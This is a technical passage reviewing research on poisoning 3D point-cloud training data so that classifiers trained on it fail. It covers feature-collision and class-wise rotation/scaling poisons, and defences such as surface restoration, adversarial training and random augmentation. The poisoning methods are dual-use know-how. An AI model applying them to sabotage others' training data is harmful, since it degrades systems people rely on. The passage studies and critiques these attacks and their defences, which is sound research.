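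These runs also confirm that FC-EM's advantage over the other penalised poisons does not come from its size. With $\beta=20$, the FC-EM poison is about as small as the REG-EM poison for the same network (Chamfer distances of $2.0\times10^{-4}$ and $1.7\times10^{-4}$), but accuracy is 59.28% with FC-EM and 86.22% with REG-EM. With $\beta=5$, FC-EM leaves accuracy at 46.43% with a distance of $4.3\times10^{-4}$, while targeted REG-AP leaves it at 72.61% with a slightly larger distance.

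FC-EM and REG-EM both take ten steps of 0.015, so step size alone cannot explain why $\beta$ barely affects REG-EM. The rough calculation for cross-entropy suggests that doubling $\beta$ from 1 to 2 should cut the Chamfer distance of the FC-EM poison to a quarter, but the distance fell only from $8.4\times10^{-4}$ to $6.7\times10^{-4}$. The shape of the feature collision loss may explain this. The loss is nearly flat when the classes are far apart in feature space and gets steeper as they approach each other, so it counteracts the penalty more strongly as the poison shrinks.

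### The loss and the penalty together

FC-EM differs from plain EM in both the poisoner's loss and the distance measure. Zhu and colleagues also ran FC-EM with the old $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.08, which allows a comparison of all four combinations of loss and distance measure on PointNet and ModelNet40.

| Distance control | Cross-entropy for the poison | Feature collision loss for the poison |
|---|---|---|
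| $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.08 | 82.98 | 59.52 |
| Chamfer penalty, β = 1 | 86.22 | 27.67 |

Changing only the loss lowers accuracy by 23 points, but the result is hardly better than targeted AP's 61.95%, and the Chamfer distance is larger ($42.0\times10^{-4}$ against $26.7\times10^{-4}$). Changing only the distance control makes EM slightly weaker. Changing both lowers accuracy by 55 points, so most of the gain depends on using them together.

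The feature loss still helps considerably in the $\ell_\infty$ version, which has no distance penalty. The degeneracy theorems concern such a penalty, so this result complicates the explanation that FC-EM works by preventing degeneracy. The feature loss probably finds better shortcuts in general, while the Chamfer penalty lets the poisoner use them more freely. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because FC-EM used batches of 128 and the cross-entropy methods used 32. But batch size had only a modest effect on FC-EM, which suggests that this difference matters little.

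### Adding the feature loss to AP

Zhu and colleagues tried the same idea on error-maximising poisons. Feature Disentanglement Error-Maximisation (FD-AP) fixes a surrogate trained on clean data, as AP does, and then solves

$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\mathcal{L}(f(x+\delta;\theta^*),y)+\zeta\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{fc}}-\beta\,D_c(x+\delta,x)\big],$$

where $\zeta$ is the weight of the feature loss. Maximising that loss scatters the features of each class and brings different classes together, the reverse of FC-EM. The cross-entropy term has to stay because the feature loss only registers which clouds share a label and not what the label is.

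In the targeted version, the poisoner replaces each label $y$ with a chosen wrong label and minimises both losses and the penalty together. If each class gets a different wrong label, two clouds share a wrong label exactly when they share a true one. The feature loss is then the same as in FC-EM. Minimising it separates the true classes, so the name "disentanglement" fits only the untargeted version.

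On ModelNet40 with PointNet, FD-AP reduced accuracy to 61.71%, and its targeted version reduced it to 52.88%. The targeted version lowered accuracy almost 20 points further than targeted REG-AP with a perturbation of similar size (a Chamfer distance of $7.0\times10^{-4}$, compared with $5.1\times10^{-4}$ for REG-AP). It also lowered accuracy more than targeted AP, at about a quarter of the Chamfer distance. Feature losses can therefore strengthen a poison even when the surrogate stays fixed.

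FD-AP is still much weaker than FC-EM. Zhu and colleagues suggest this is because feature similarity takes a long time to optimise, noting that contrastive learning often runs for 1,000 epochs, while FD-AP makes its poison in a single pass. Another possible reason is that FC-EM's surrogate keeps learning from the poisoned clouds, so the poisoner can reinforce whatever pattern the surrogate has begun to use, which isn't possible with a fixed surrogate trained on clean data.

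### Mixing in clean data

FC-EM depends heavily on control of the whole training set. Zhu and colleagues left part of ModelNet40 clean and trained PointNet on the mixture.

| Clean share of the training set | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 27.67 |
| 1% | 65.24 |
| 5% | 75.73 |
| 10% | 79.42 |
| 20% | 82.29 |
| 40% | 85.62 |
| 70% | 87.07 |
| 100% | 90.70 |

One per cent of the training set is about 98 clouds, or between two and three per category, yet these more than double the accuracy. Zhu and colleagues regard this as a general weakness of availability poisoning, since image poisons have it too, and leave a more resilient method to future work.

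The result nearly rules out sabotage, because most trainers combine data from several sources. Whether the method still protects a data owner depends on how accurate a network trained on the clean clouds alone would be, which Zhu and colleagues did not report. If the 98 clean clouds alone gave about 65%, the poisoned ones added almost nothing, as with images, and the owner's data is still nearly useless to the trainer. If they gave much less, the clean clouds must have helped the network learn real shapes from the poisoned ones, and the protection failed. The second outcome is quite possible, since two or three examples are very few for learning what a category looks like.

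A trainer without clean data may not notice the poisoning. On fully poisoned data, both training and validation accuracy approached 100% within the first few epochs, while accuracy on clean test data stayed low throughout. The validation accuracy is misleading because a trainer would normally take the validation set from the same released data, which contain the same shortcut. Stopping early does not help either, because with FC-EM, unlike some image poisons, there was no period when the network learned useful features before the shortcut took over.

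Because the method depends on complete poisoning, it is also awkward for an owner who wants some people to use the data. Wang and colleagues, who developed a different poison for point clouds at about the same time, criticise FC-EM for ignoring authorised users, who receive the same poisoned clouds as everybody else. The owner could send them the shifts to subtract, but each cloud has its own table of 1,024 shifts, which takes up as much space as the clean cloud.

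## Poisoning by rotating, scaling and bending each class

A poisoner can apply one geometric change to each class, which requires neither a surrogate model nor a separate table of shifts for every cloud. For example, the poisoner might rotate all the chairs by 70° and shrink them by a quarter, and rotate all the tables by 10° and shrink them by a third. This requires only the labels and some random numbers. It involves no bi-level optimisation, so it has no penalised objective that could degenerate.

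Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PointAPA*, did this with rotations alone, turning each category by a different angle. They report that the method lowered accuracy by 40.6% to 73.1% compared with clean training, on datasets that included real scans from self-driving cars. Much of the same team then combined several kinds of change in *Unlearnable 3D Point Clouds*, in a method called UMT (class-wise multi-transformation), and added a way for authorised users to restore the data.

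### Drawing the parameters

UMT draws on four kinds of change. The table shows what each one does to a point $(x,y,z)$, where the $z$-axis is vertical, and the range from which the poisoner samples each class's parameters.

| Change | Effect on a point | Range for each class |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Turns about the $x$, $y$ and $z$ axes | 0–15°, 0–15° and 0–120° |
| Scaling | $(\lambda x,\lambda y,\lambda z)$ | $\lambda$ from 0.6 to 0.8 |
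| Twist | Turns about the $z$ axis by $\theta z$ | $\theta$ from 0° to 20° |
| Shear | $(x+sz,\ y+tz,\ z)$ | $s$ and $t$ from 0 to 0.4 |

Rotation and scaling preserve an object's shape. A twist turns the object's top and bottom in opposite directions, and a shear makes it lean. Besides translations, Wang and colleagues rejected tapering and reflection. Tapering narrows an object towards one end and can flatten it completely. There are only three reflections in the coordinate planes, too few for most datasets.

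The poisoner draws new random scaling, twist and shear parameters for each class. For rotation, the poisoner draws $\lceil\sqrt[3]{N}\rceil$ angles per axis for $N$ classes, forms every combination, and picks $N$ of them at random. ModelNet40 has 40 classes, so it requires four angles per axis, which give 64 combinations.

No two classes share a full combination, but many share the large angle about the vertical axis. There are only four such angles for 40 classes, so at least ten classes must share one of them, and their rotations can differ only in the small tilts. Scaling gives the network another way to tell these classes apart, which may partly explain why it adds so much to rotation.

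The poisoner multiplies the chosen matrices into a single change for each class, such as

$$T=R\,S\,W\,H,$$

where $R$ is the rotation, $S$ the scaling, $W$ the twist and $H$ the shear. The rightmost matrix acts first. The twist is not one fixed matrix, because its angle depends on the height of the point.

### An example with two classes

Suppose that a dataset contains equal numbers of chairs and tables, and that the furthest point of every clean cloud is at distance 1 from the centre. The poisoner turns the chairs by 90° about the vertical axis and scales them by 0.8, and turns the tables by 30° and scales them by 0.6. Leaving out the small tilts, the two matrices are

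$$T_{\text{chair}}=0.8\begin{pmatrix}0&-1&0\\1&0&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad T_{\text{table}}=0.6\begin{pmatrix}0.866&-0.5&0\\0.5&0.866&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

A point at $(0.6,0,0.8)$ on a chair moves to $(0,0.48,0.64)$, which is 0.8 from the centre. The same point on a table moves to $(0.31,0.18,0.48)$, which is 0.6 from the centre.

A network can now classify the whole training set by checking whether any point lies further than 0.7 from the centre, without learning anything about backs or legs. This check is easy for PointNet because max pooling keeps extreme points. But every clean cloud reaches a distance of 1, so this network would classify every clean table as a chair and score 50%, no better than guessing.

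An authorised user who knows the angle and the scale factor can reverse the change. Dividing the chair's point by 0.8 gives $(0,0.6,0.8)$, and rotating it back by 90° gives the original $(0.6,0,0.8)$.

### Why the change has to follow the class

Wang and colleagues compared three ways of assigning changes by training PointNet on ModelNet10, a ten-category subset of ModelNet40. They gave each example its own random change, applied one change to the whole dataset, or gave each class its own change. PointNet scored 89.32% after training on clean data. The table gives its percentage accuracy on clean test data after training on each kind of altered data.

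| Assignment | Rotation | Scaling | Shear | Twist | Tapering | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per example | 91.52 | 87.78 | 89.10 | 92.62 | 90.31 | 90.31 |
| One for all data | 87.89 | 79.41 | 85.79 | 92.18 | 88.22 | 88.22 |
| Class-wise | 29.85 | 20.81 | 67.84 | 63.22 | 52.42 | 36.67 |

The published averages are 89.80% for per-example changes, 83.45% for one common change and 45.14% for class-wise changes. The first two don't match the figures in their rows, which average 90.27% and 86.95%. Tapering and translation have identical figures in both rows, so one set may have been copied by mistake. If so, the published averages imply that the correct figures are about 87.5% for per-example changes and 67.2% for one common change, and one common change could do moderate damage. Class-wise changes are far more harmful either way.

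Only a class-wise change can act as a shortcut, because a random change to each example, or the same change to every example, gives no information about the label. Random changes work as data augmentation, the standard practice of varying training examples so that a model works in more situations, and random rotations and twists even raised accuracy slightly. Applying the same change to every example only makes the training data differ from the test data, which lowered accuracy by about ten points when every training object was shrunk by 20%.

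The rotation tests exaggerate the difference because the class-wise rotations could be much larger, reaching 120° about the vertical axis. The common rotation was 10° about each axis, and the random ones were at most 20°. The scaling comparison is fairer because the random and class-wise factors both came from the range 0.6 to 0.8. Accuracy was 87.78% with random factors and 20.81% with class-wise ones.

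In another experiment, the poisoner both rotated and scaled the data, using random changes in some classes and class-wise changes in the others. Four networks averaged 78.42% accuracy when all ten classes had random changes. The average fell to 67.73% when two classes had class-wise changes, to 51.27% with six, and to 21.48% with all ten. A poisoner who controls only a few classes can therefore still do some harm.

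### Matched and swapped test sets

Wang and colleagues also altered the test clouds to find out what PointNet had learned. In one version of the test set, they gave each class the same change as in training. In another, they permuted the changes among the classes, so that chairs might get the tables' rotation.

| Test clouds | Rotation | Scaling | Shear | Twist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same changes as in training | 99.67 | 93.80 | 97.91 | 94.05 |
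| Changes permuted among classes | 10.68 | 38.22 | 58.37 | 60.68 |
| No changes | 29.85 | 20.81 | 67.84 | 63.22 |

PointNet classifies rotated clouds almost perfectly when the rotation matches the class, which is better than it does on clean clouds after clean training. When the rotations are permuted, its accuracy drops to roughly the 10% expected from guessing. It evidently relies on the rotation to predict the class and makes little use of shape. An even more direct test would count how often the network predicts the rotation's class, as Liu and colleagues did for image perturbations.

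The evidence is weaker for shear and twist. PointNet still classifies most of the clouds correctly when these changes are permuted among the classes, so it must have learned a good deal about shape too. In these cases, the shortcut makes training easier but doesn't completely replace learning from shape.

Scaling is the only one of the four for which clean clouds are harder to classify than permuted ones. The class-wise factors are all between 0.6 and 0.8, so a permuted cloud is still about the same size as the training clouds, while a clean cloud is larger than any of them. With rotation and scaling together, three networks averaged 19.28% accuracy when the factors came from 0.6 to 0.8, but 26.91% when the range extended to 1.0 and 32.30% when it extended to 1.2. Part of the damage therefore comes from a mismatch in size between the training and test data.

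### Results on twelve classifiers

The main experiments cover five datasets and twelve networks, with three runs for each combination. The poisoner altered the whole training set. The table gives the average accuracy of the twelve networks on clean test data.

| Dataset | Clean | Rotation | Rotation and scaling | With twist added | With twist and shear added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelNet40 | 85.89 | 31.17 | 14.09 | 13.19 | 13.36 |
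| ModelNet10 | 89.61 | 38.50 | 23.61 | 27.27 | 23.19 |
| ShapeNetPart | 97.46 | 56.89 | 30.70 | 38.52 | 35.02 |
| ScanObjectNN | 66.91 | 55.87 | 25.35 | 24.44 | 21.70 |
| KITTI | 98.84 | 55.71 | 47.26 | 51.15 | 57.09 |

Rotation and scaling together reduce average accuracy on ModelNet40 from 85.89% to 14.09%. PointNet falls to 8.30%, compared with 27.67% under FC-EM on the same dataset, though the comparison is only approximate because the two teams trained their networks differently. On KITTI, a dataset of driving scans, guessing would already give about 50% accuracy because only two classes were used, vehicles and humans, which makes the result there look weak.

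UMT uses no surrogate, so the poisoner doesn't have to guess the trainer's network. On ModelNet40 with rotation and scaling, ten of the twelve networks scored below 19%, and the other two scored about 25%. The random draw of parameters had little effect there, with standard deviations below five points. It had a much larger effect on KITTI, where DGCNN averaged 38.93% after rotation alone, with a standard deviation of 33 points. KITTI has only two classes, and their random angles can easily be similar.

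Twist and shear add little to the damage and sometimes reduce it, but they are meant to make the poisoning harder to counter. In the instructions for the published *UnlearnablePC* code, Wang, Li and colleagues describe the version with only rotation and scaling as fragile against networks that ignore rotations.

Wang and colleagues also tested semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a category to every point of a scene. On S3DIS, a dataset of scanned rooms with 13 categories such as floors and chairs, rotation and scaling cut the average accuracy of three networks from 76.16% to 35.97%. The accuracy of PointNet++ fell from 74.76% to 15.89%, but that of SegNN, a non-parametric network, fell only from 79.00% to 66.41%. In a scene, the attack presumably moves the points of each category separately. Chairs turned one way and a floor turned another would no longer line up, so the poison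 would be much easier to see than on single objects.

### Restoring the data for authorised users

The owner sends each authorised user the parameters over a secure channel. The user then undoes the changes for each class in reverse order:

$$T^{-1}=H^{-1}W^{-1}S^{-1}R^{-1}.$$

The inverse of a rotation matrix is its transpose, and the inverse of scaling by $\lambda$ is scaling by $1/\lambda$. To undo the twist, the user needs each point's height when the twist was applied. The twist doesn't change heights, so the user can read them from the cloud after undoing the rotation and scaling.

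For ModelNet40, rotation and scaling take four numbers per class, or 160 in total. The FC-EM shifts for the same training set would take about 30 million (three coordinates for each of 1,024 points in 9,843 clouds). Wang and colleagues report that networks trained on the restored data were about as accurate as those trained on clean data. This is expected because inverting the transformations recovers the original coordinates, apart from rounding errors.

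Such a small key is also easier to recover. Without the twist, each class's change is a single matrix with nine entries. A trainer who obtained the clean version of one chair could work out the matrix from three well-chosen pairs of matching points and then restore every chair in the dataset. With FC-EM, one clean chair would reveal only the shifts applied to that chair.

### What the theorem proves

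Wang and colleagues support UMT with a theorem about a simplified problem with two classes, labelled $y=1$ and $y=-1$. Each example is a vector of $d$ numbers, equal to $y\mu$ plus normally distributed noise with variance 1 in every direction. The two classes therefore form round clusters centred on $\mu$ and $-\mu$. The best possible classifier, the Bayes classifier, classifies each example by which side of the plane $\mu^\top x=0$ it lies on. Its accuracy is $\Phi(\lVert\mu\rVert_2)$, where $\Phi(a)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $a$.

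The poisoner multiplies class $y$ by $T_y=\lambda_yR_y$, a rotation and a scaling. The class remains a round cluster, now centred on $yT_y\mu$ with variance $\lambda_y^2$. Setting the two probability densities equal gives the best boundary for the poisoned data:

$$(\lambda_{-1}^{-2}-\lambda_1^{-2})\,x^\top x+2\big[(\lambda_{-1}^{-2}T_{-1}+\lambda_1^{-2}T_1)\mu\big]^\top x+2d\ln\frac{\lambda_{-1}}{\lambda_1}=0 .$$

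If the two scale factors differ, this boundary is a sphere, and the class that was shrunk more lies inside it. This resembles the rule in the example above, where a distance of 0.7 from the centre separated tables from chairs.

The theorem gives an upper bound on how accurately this boundary classifies clean data. It also states that for any $\mu\neq0$ there are matrices that make the accuracy lower than that of the clean boundary. The last step of the proof uses numerical examples to show that both halves of the bound can be small, but the values chosen for the two halves contradict each other. Together they imply that an inner product is $1/24$, whereas the proof requires it to be far below zero.

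The final statement is still true and has a much shorter proof. Rotating both classes so that $\mu$ lands on $-\mu$ swaps the clusters. The best boundary then assigns the labels the wrong way round, and accuracy on clean data falls to $1-\Phi(\lVert\mu\rVert_2)$. With $\lVert\mu\rVert_2=2$, it drops from 97.7% to 2.3%. But this proof applies the same rotation to all the data, and changes of that kind did little damage in the experiments with PointNet. The theorem therefore cannot explain why class-wise changes work so much better.

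The theorem's setting is also far from that of a real network. Real chairs are not one template plus random noise, and the order of their points is arbitrary. More importantly, the Bayes classifier makes the best use of all the information in the training data, while a shortcut works because a network relies on a simple pattern and makes little use of the rest. The tests with matched and permuted changes are much better evidence of this reliance than the theorem is.

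### How visible the changes are

UMT's changes are far larger than the imperceptible perturbations that Zhu and colleagues describe. A 120° rotation moves a point that lies half a unit from the axis by 0.87 units, more than ten times their 0.08 limit on coordinate shifts. Shrinking a sphere from radius 1 to 0.7 gives a Chamfer distance of about 0.18, which is 180 times their visibility threshold for ModelNet40.

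These measures overstate how suspicious the clouds look. A rotated chair has no spikes or stray points, and a person who sees it alone has no reason to expect a particular size or orientation. Wang and colleagues therefore argue that the changes are hard to detect, but they report no test with human viewers. Someone who looked through a whole class would be more likely to notice the changes, because every chair would lean the same way.

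Networks trained on clean data also classify the altered clouds less accurately. When Wang and colleagues tested four such networks on ModelNet10 clouds that they had rotated and scaled, average accuracy fell from 91.14% to 67.73%. They conclude that a clean model classifies both kinds of data effectively, which overstates the result for the altered clouds.

The changes are harder to hide when real objects have a known size and position. Scaling would shrink a 1.8-metre pedestrian to between 1.08 and 1.44 metres, and a tilt of 15° would lift some of a car's wheels off the road. If a hospital shrank its scans of blood vessels by 40%, nobody without the key could use them for measurement.

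### If the trainer rescales every object

Many pipelines for point clouds move each object's centre to the origin and divide its coordinates by the distance to the furthest point. This removes any uniform scaling, so a chair and a copy at 70% of its size end up identical. Wang and colleagues rejected translations because pre-processing removes them, but the same objection applies to scaling.

The paper's experiments do not seem to have included this step after the poisoning. The paper does not mention it, and class-wise scaling alone reduced PointNet's accuracy on ModelNet10 to 20.81%, which could not have happened if the pipeline had rescaled every training cloud. Class-wise translation also lowered accuracy considerably, so the pipeline presumably did not re-centre the clouds either.

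Rescaling would leave the combined poison with roughly the effect of rotation alone. On ModelNet40, average accuracy would be about 31% instead of 14%, so the poison would still do great damage. On ScanObjectNN, it would be about 56%, only 11 points below the clean result. The poison would thus lose most of its effect on scans of real objects, which owners are more likely to want to protect. Such scans may already face in many directions, which would make a class-wise rotation less distinctive.

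## Cleaning and withstanding poisoned point clouds

Someone training on poisoned point clouds can repair the points, change the training procedure, choose a network that the poison affects less, or look for the poison in the features. Which of these works depends on how the poison encodes the label. FC-EM encodes it in small shifts of individual points, while the basic version of UMT gives each class its own orientation and size.

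Zhu and colleagues tested five defences with PointNet on ModelNet40. The table gives percentage accuracy on clean test data. The first row shows how much each defence lowers accuracy when the training data are not poisoned.

| Training data | No defence | IF-Defense | PGD training | TRADES | Mixup | RSMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90.70 | 87.12 | 82.62 | 78.77 | 89.95 | 89.26 |
| EM | 82.98 | 80.79 | 65.48 | 70.22 | 84.00 | 82.90 |
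| AP | 69.37 | 75.81 | 78.97 | 76.94 | 76.05 | 71.27 |
| Targeted AP | 61.95 | 76.05 | 75.97 | 72.97 | 67.02 | 63.70 |
| FC-EM | 27.67 | 75.73 | 49.59 | 52.80 | 65.32 | 51.86 |

Wang and colleagues tested a different set of defences against UMT, also on ModelNet40, with ten networks. Neither team tried its defences on the other's poison, so we have to infer how they would perform.

### Deleting points

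Statistical outlier removal deletes points that lie unusually far from their neighbours. For each point, the trainer computes the average distance to its $k$ nearest neighbours. If these averages have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over the whole cloud, the trainer deletes every point whose average exceeds $\mu+\alpha\sigma$. Wang and colleagues used $k=2$ and $\alpha=1.1$. With these settings, if $\mu=0.05$ and $\sigma=0.02$, the trainer deletes every point whose average distance to its two nearest neighbours exceeds 0.072.

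Random subsampling is cruder because the trainer deletes a fixed number of points, here 500 out of 1,024, regardless of their position. This can thin out a pattern that depends on a few particular points.

Neither method helps against UMT, nor does adding small random noise to every coordinate. The ten networks averaged 14.73% accuracy after outlier removal, 15.04% after subsampling and 14.88% with added noise. Wang's main experiments imply averages of 14.7% for the same networks with no defence and 84.86% with clean data.

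Outlier removal fails here because rotating a cloud leaves the distances between its points unchanged, and shrinking it multiplies those distances, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ by the same factor. It therefore deletes the same points from the poisoned chair as it would from the clean one. Subsampling also fails, because it leaves a sparser chair that still has the wrong size and faces the wrong way.

Outlier removal should be more useful against EM and AP, whose poisoned clouds contain obvious spikes. Zhu's team did not test it on its own, but it is the first step of IF-Defense.

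### Rebuilding the surface

Wu and colleagues introduced IF-Defense in 2020 to clean adversarial examples before a trained network classifies them. A trainer can also use it to clean a training set. "IF" stands for implicit function, here a function that takes any position in space and returns the probability that the position lies inside the object. The object's surface is the set of positions where this probability equals a chosen threshold.

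After removing outliers, the method estimates the implicit function with a network trained on clean shapes. It then moves the points until they lie close to the estimated surface and are evenly spread.

This is by far the best of the five defences against FC-EM. It raises accuracy from 27.67% to 75.73%, compared with 87.12% for clean data under the same defence. The accuracy gap between clean and poisoned data shrinks from 63 points to 11. Both steps of the repair seem well suited to this poison, because FC-EM pushes some points off the surface and bunches others together. Some of the remaining gap may come from shifts that the restoration network treats as real features of the shape.

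Zhu and colleagues conclude that FC-EM outperforms every other poison under every defence. However, its large advantage over older methods disappears when the trainer uses IF-Defense to restore the surfaces. Its lead over AP is then only 0.08 percentage points, which is too small to be meaningful when each setting has one reported value.

The restored accuracy happens to equal the 75.73% that PointNet reached with no defence when 5% of the training set was clean, so a trainer with about 490 trustworthy clouds could do as well without restoration. IF-Defense also depends on clean data, though less directly, because its network must learn what real shapes look like. ModelNet40 is a favourable case because clean models of chairs and tables are easy to find. A restoration network could smooth away the small bulge that distinguishes an aneurysm from a healthy blood vessel. Zhu's team did not test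 the defence on their medical data.

Restoring the surface would probably do little against UMT. Even a perfect restoration of a rotated, shrunken chair would leave it rotated and shrunken, so the poison would remain. An imperfect restoration could even add errors if the restoration network had learned only from upright objects.

Similar methods exist for images. Zhu and colleagues mention two 2023 studies in which trainers purified poisoned images with a pretrained diffusion model, a network that turns noisy images into realistic ones. Small irregularities should also be easier for such a model to remove than a change that leaves every object looking natural.

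### Adversarial training

The PGD training column gives the results of standard adversarial training, in which the network learns only from freshly perturbed examples. TRADES also trains on the unperturbed version of each example and penalizes differences between the network's predictions for the two versions.

The method works well against AP. With PGD training, accuracy rises from 69.37% to 78.97%, less than four points below the result for clean data. AP consists of adversarial perturbations, which this kind of training teaches a network to withstand.

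The same training reaches only 49.59% against FC-EM, compared with 82.62% on clean data. TRADES does slightly better, reaching 52.80%, compared with 78.77% on clean data. FC-EM sets no fixed limit on how far a single point may move, so some points probably move farther than the network has been trained to withstand.

Surprisingly, adversarial training, the standard remedy for EM on images, lowers accuracy here from 82.98% to 65.48%. Even allowing for the accuracy that adversarial training loses on clean data, the poison does more than twice as much damage with the defence as without it. The training perturbations may have been small enough to leave the EM pattern intact but large enough to hide fine details of shape, which could have made the network rely even more on the poison. Zhu and colleagues do not report the size of the perturbations, so this is hard to check.

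Adversarial training is also poorly suited to defending against UMT. A rotation can move a point by several times the 0.08 limit Zhu's team used for EM and AP, and a network that withstood arbitrary shifts that large would have trouble recognising any shape.

### Mixing examples

Mixup creates a new training example by averaging two others and their labels:

$$\tilde x=\lambda x_a+(1-\lambda)x_b,\qquad \tilde y=\lambda y_a+(1-\lambda)y_b .$$

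With $\lambda=0.7$, mixing a chair and a table produces a blend that the network should classify as 70% chair and 30% table. Mixing images averages matching pixels, but point clouds have no matching points, so the blend depends on how the trainer pairs the chair's points with the table's.

RSMix replaces a compact region of one point cloud with a region from another, without deforming either piece, instead of averaging the two clouds. It labels the mixed cloud according to the share of points from each object.

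Mixup raises accuracy on FC-EM data to 65.32%, compared with 89.95% on clean data. RSMix reaches only 51.86%, compared with 89.26%. This is probably because Mixup's averaging weakens every shift, while RSMix moves pieces intact and so preserves their poisoned arrangement of points. Mixup lowers accuracy on clean data by less than one percentage point, so a trainer who only vaguely suspects poisoning could use it routinely. PGD training lowers it by eight points and is less effective against this poison.

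### Random rotation and scaling

A trainer who suspects UMT can further rotate and rescale every training cloud at random. This makes the rotation and scale that the poisoner applied to each class less reliable clues to the label. Wang and colleagues assumed that the trainer knew the poisoner had used rotation and scaling, but did not know the parameters.

The table shows accuracy on clean test data for four of the ten networks and the average for all ten. The first row uses clean training data without the random changes, and the other rows use training data poisoned with rotation and scaling. RIConv++ is designed to be unaffected by rotation, and 3DGCN by scale.

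| Training | PointNet | PointMLP | RIConv++ | 3DGCN | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 86.10 | 87.66 | 85.82 | 84.89 | 84.86 |
| Poison, random rotation | 10.94 | 20.37 | 12.09 | 55.64 | 19.63 |
| Poison, random scaling | 22.33 | 24.39 | 73.62 | 27.48 | 29.60 |
| Poison, both | 63.49 | 78.94 | 78.04 | 64.00 | 56.19 |

Randomizing only rotation or only scaling is rarely enough, because the network can still use the other as a clue. Random scaling alone works for RIConv++, which is already insensitive to rotation, and random rotation alone gives 3DGCN its first real improvement. Randomizing both raises average accuracy to 56.19%, but results vary widely by network. PointMLP comes within nine percentage points of its clean accuracy, while PointNet++ reaches only 34.44%.

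The remaining 28.67-point gap, which Wang and colleagues regard as evidence that UMT is robust, may largely reflect a weak defence. The random scale factors ranged from 0.8 to 1.25, which blurs the difference in size between classes without removing it. If the poisoner shrank tables to 0.6 and chairs to 0.8 of their original size, random scaling would leave tables at 0.48 to 0.75 and chairs at 0.64 to 1. Any object above 0.75 would still be certain to be a chair. Rescaling every object to the same size would remove this clue.

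The random rotations also covered only a small part of the possible orientations. Wang's team turned each cloud by the same random angle about all three axes, but an arbitrary orientation requires three independent angles. The rotated tables may have covered a different part from the rotated chairs. Choosing the three angles independently would hide the class's rotation better.

It is also unclear how much the random changes lower accuracy on clean data, because the clean baseline was trained without them. Large random rotations can make the task harder for an ordinary network when all the test objects are upright, so they, rather than the poison, may account for some of the gap.

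Adding twist and shear to the poison gives the trainer more changes to undo. On ModelNet10, four networks averaged 24.45% accuracy when trained on data poisoned with all four kinds of change. When the trainer also applied random versions of all four, the average rose to 48.46%, compared with 91.14% with clean training data. PointNet improved only from 16.19% to 25.99%, but DGCNN rose from 17.62% to 61.89%.

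Random rotation and scaling would probably do little against FC-EM, because they preserve the arrangement of points within each cloud. They could still help if FC-EM's pattern depended on shifts in a particular direction.

### Searching for the right augmentation

The trainer may not know which kind of change to randomise. Dang, Sura and Xiong (2026), in *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets*, automate this choice for images. They train a network on the poisoned data until it relies on the shortcut, then freeze it and search up to 18 operations, including shearing, blurring and colour changes, for the combinations that raise its loss the most. Penalties keep the altered image close to the original, both in its pixels and in the features computed by a network trained on clean images. The idea is that a change that preserves the content but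 greatly raises the loss has probably broken the shortcut.

Ordinary training with the operations chosen by the search left accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images near 25%, because many of the random draws did not disrupt the shortcut enough. Dang and colleagues therefore made several altered versions of each image during the first part of training and used only the one with the highest loss. With this schedule, a ResNet-18 reached 80.0% on EM data, compared with 77.29% when they drew the operations at random.

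When the search had used EM data, random operations gave higher accuracy than the learned choice on two of the other poisons, including autoregressive poison. The method thus seems to specialise in one kind of shortcut, much as random scaling does when a poison uses size.

Dang and colleagues tested only images, but a version for point clouds could search over rotation, scaling, twist and shear instead of blurring and colour. It would need a different measure of closeness, since a rotated chair has the same shape but very different coordinates.

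### Augmentation that spreads the poison

Some trainers enlarge a dataset with synthetic objects made by a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce new examples that resemble the training data. Because a GAN tends to reproduce common features, one might expect it to leave out a minority of poisoned examples.

Lazrag, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Assessing the Operational Impact of Poisoning Attacks over Augmented 3D Point Cloud*, a study aimed at connected and autonomous vehicles. They trained a classifier to tell two kinds of object apart, using 1,500 training files and 300 test files of each kind. The poisoner randomly deleted half the points from up to 40% of the training files in one class, the target class, and kept the labels. They compared training the classifier directly on these files with training it on a set of the same size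 in which the target class's files came from a GAN that had learned from that class's poisoned set.

With 40% of the target class poisoned, the F1-score was 0.93 without the GAN and 0.79 with it. Lazrag and colleagues also counted how many more target objects the classifier missed after the poisoning than before. These additional misses made up 5.8% of the 600 test files without the GAN and 17.6% with it, which works out to about 35 and 106 of the 300 target objects.

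The result makes sense if the GAN learns a compromise between complete and damaged shapes. Every synthetic object may then have some of the damage, whereas a classifier trained without the GAN can still learn what the objects look like from the 60% of the target class that is intact. Lazrag and colleagues report small variation across the five runs in each average.

Lazrag and colleagues suggest that other augmentation techniques could have comparable effects, but the study does not show that augmentation in general spreads poison. Random rotation and scaling are not trained on the poisoned data, and they weakened UMT. The study's poison is also quite unlike FC-EM or UMT, since it consists of points missing from only part of one class.

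Despite the vehicle setting, the experiments don't use driving data. The objects come from ModelNet, the source of the computer-aided designs in ModelNet40. Lazrag and colleagues feed the rates of missed objects into a model of a vehicle's systems and estimate that the impact on decision-making rises from 4% to 13% when the trainer uses the GAN. They set some of the links in that model by hand, so the estimate is weak evidence about real accidents. A trainer should still check the original data before generating more from them.

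### Networks that ignore rotation or size

A trainer can choose a network that never receives a clue such as the object's orientation, instead of randomising that clue. RIConv++ describes each point by distances and angles relative to its neighbours, which stay the same when the object rotates. The table shows the accuracy of RIConv++ on clean test data in Wang's experiments.

| Dataset | Clean | Rotation | Rotation and scaling | With twist and shear added |
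|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelNet40 | 84.59 | 75.86 | 10.48 | 18.09 |
| ModelNet10 | 87.90 | 86.72 | 16.53 | 26.41 |
| ShapeNetPart | 96.70 | 96.93 | 5.05 | 32.22 |
| ScanObjectNN | 66.34 | 62.33 | 10.76 | 31.83 |
| KITTI | 99.64 | 98.53 | 99.80 | 99.34 |

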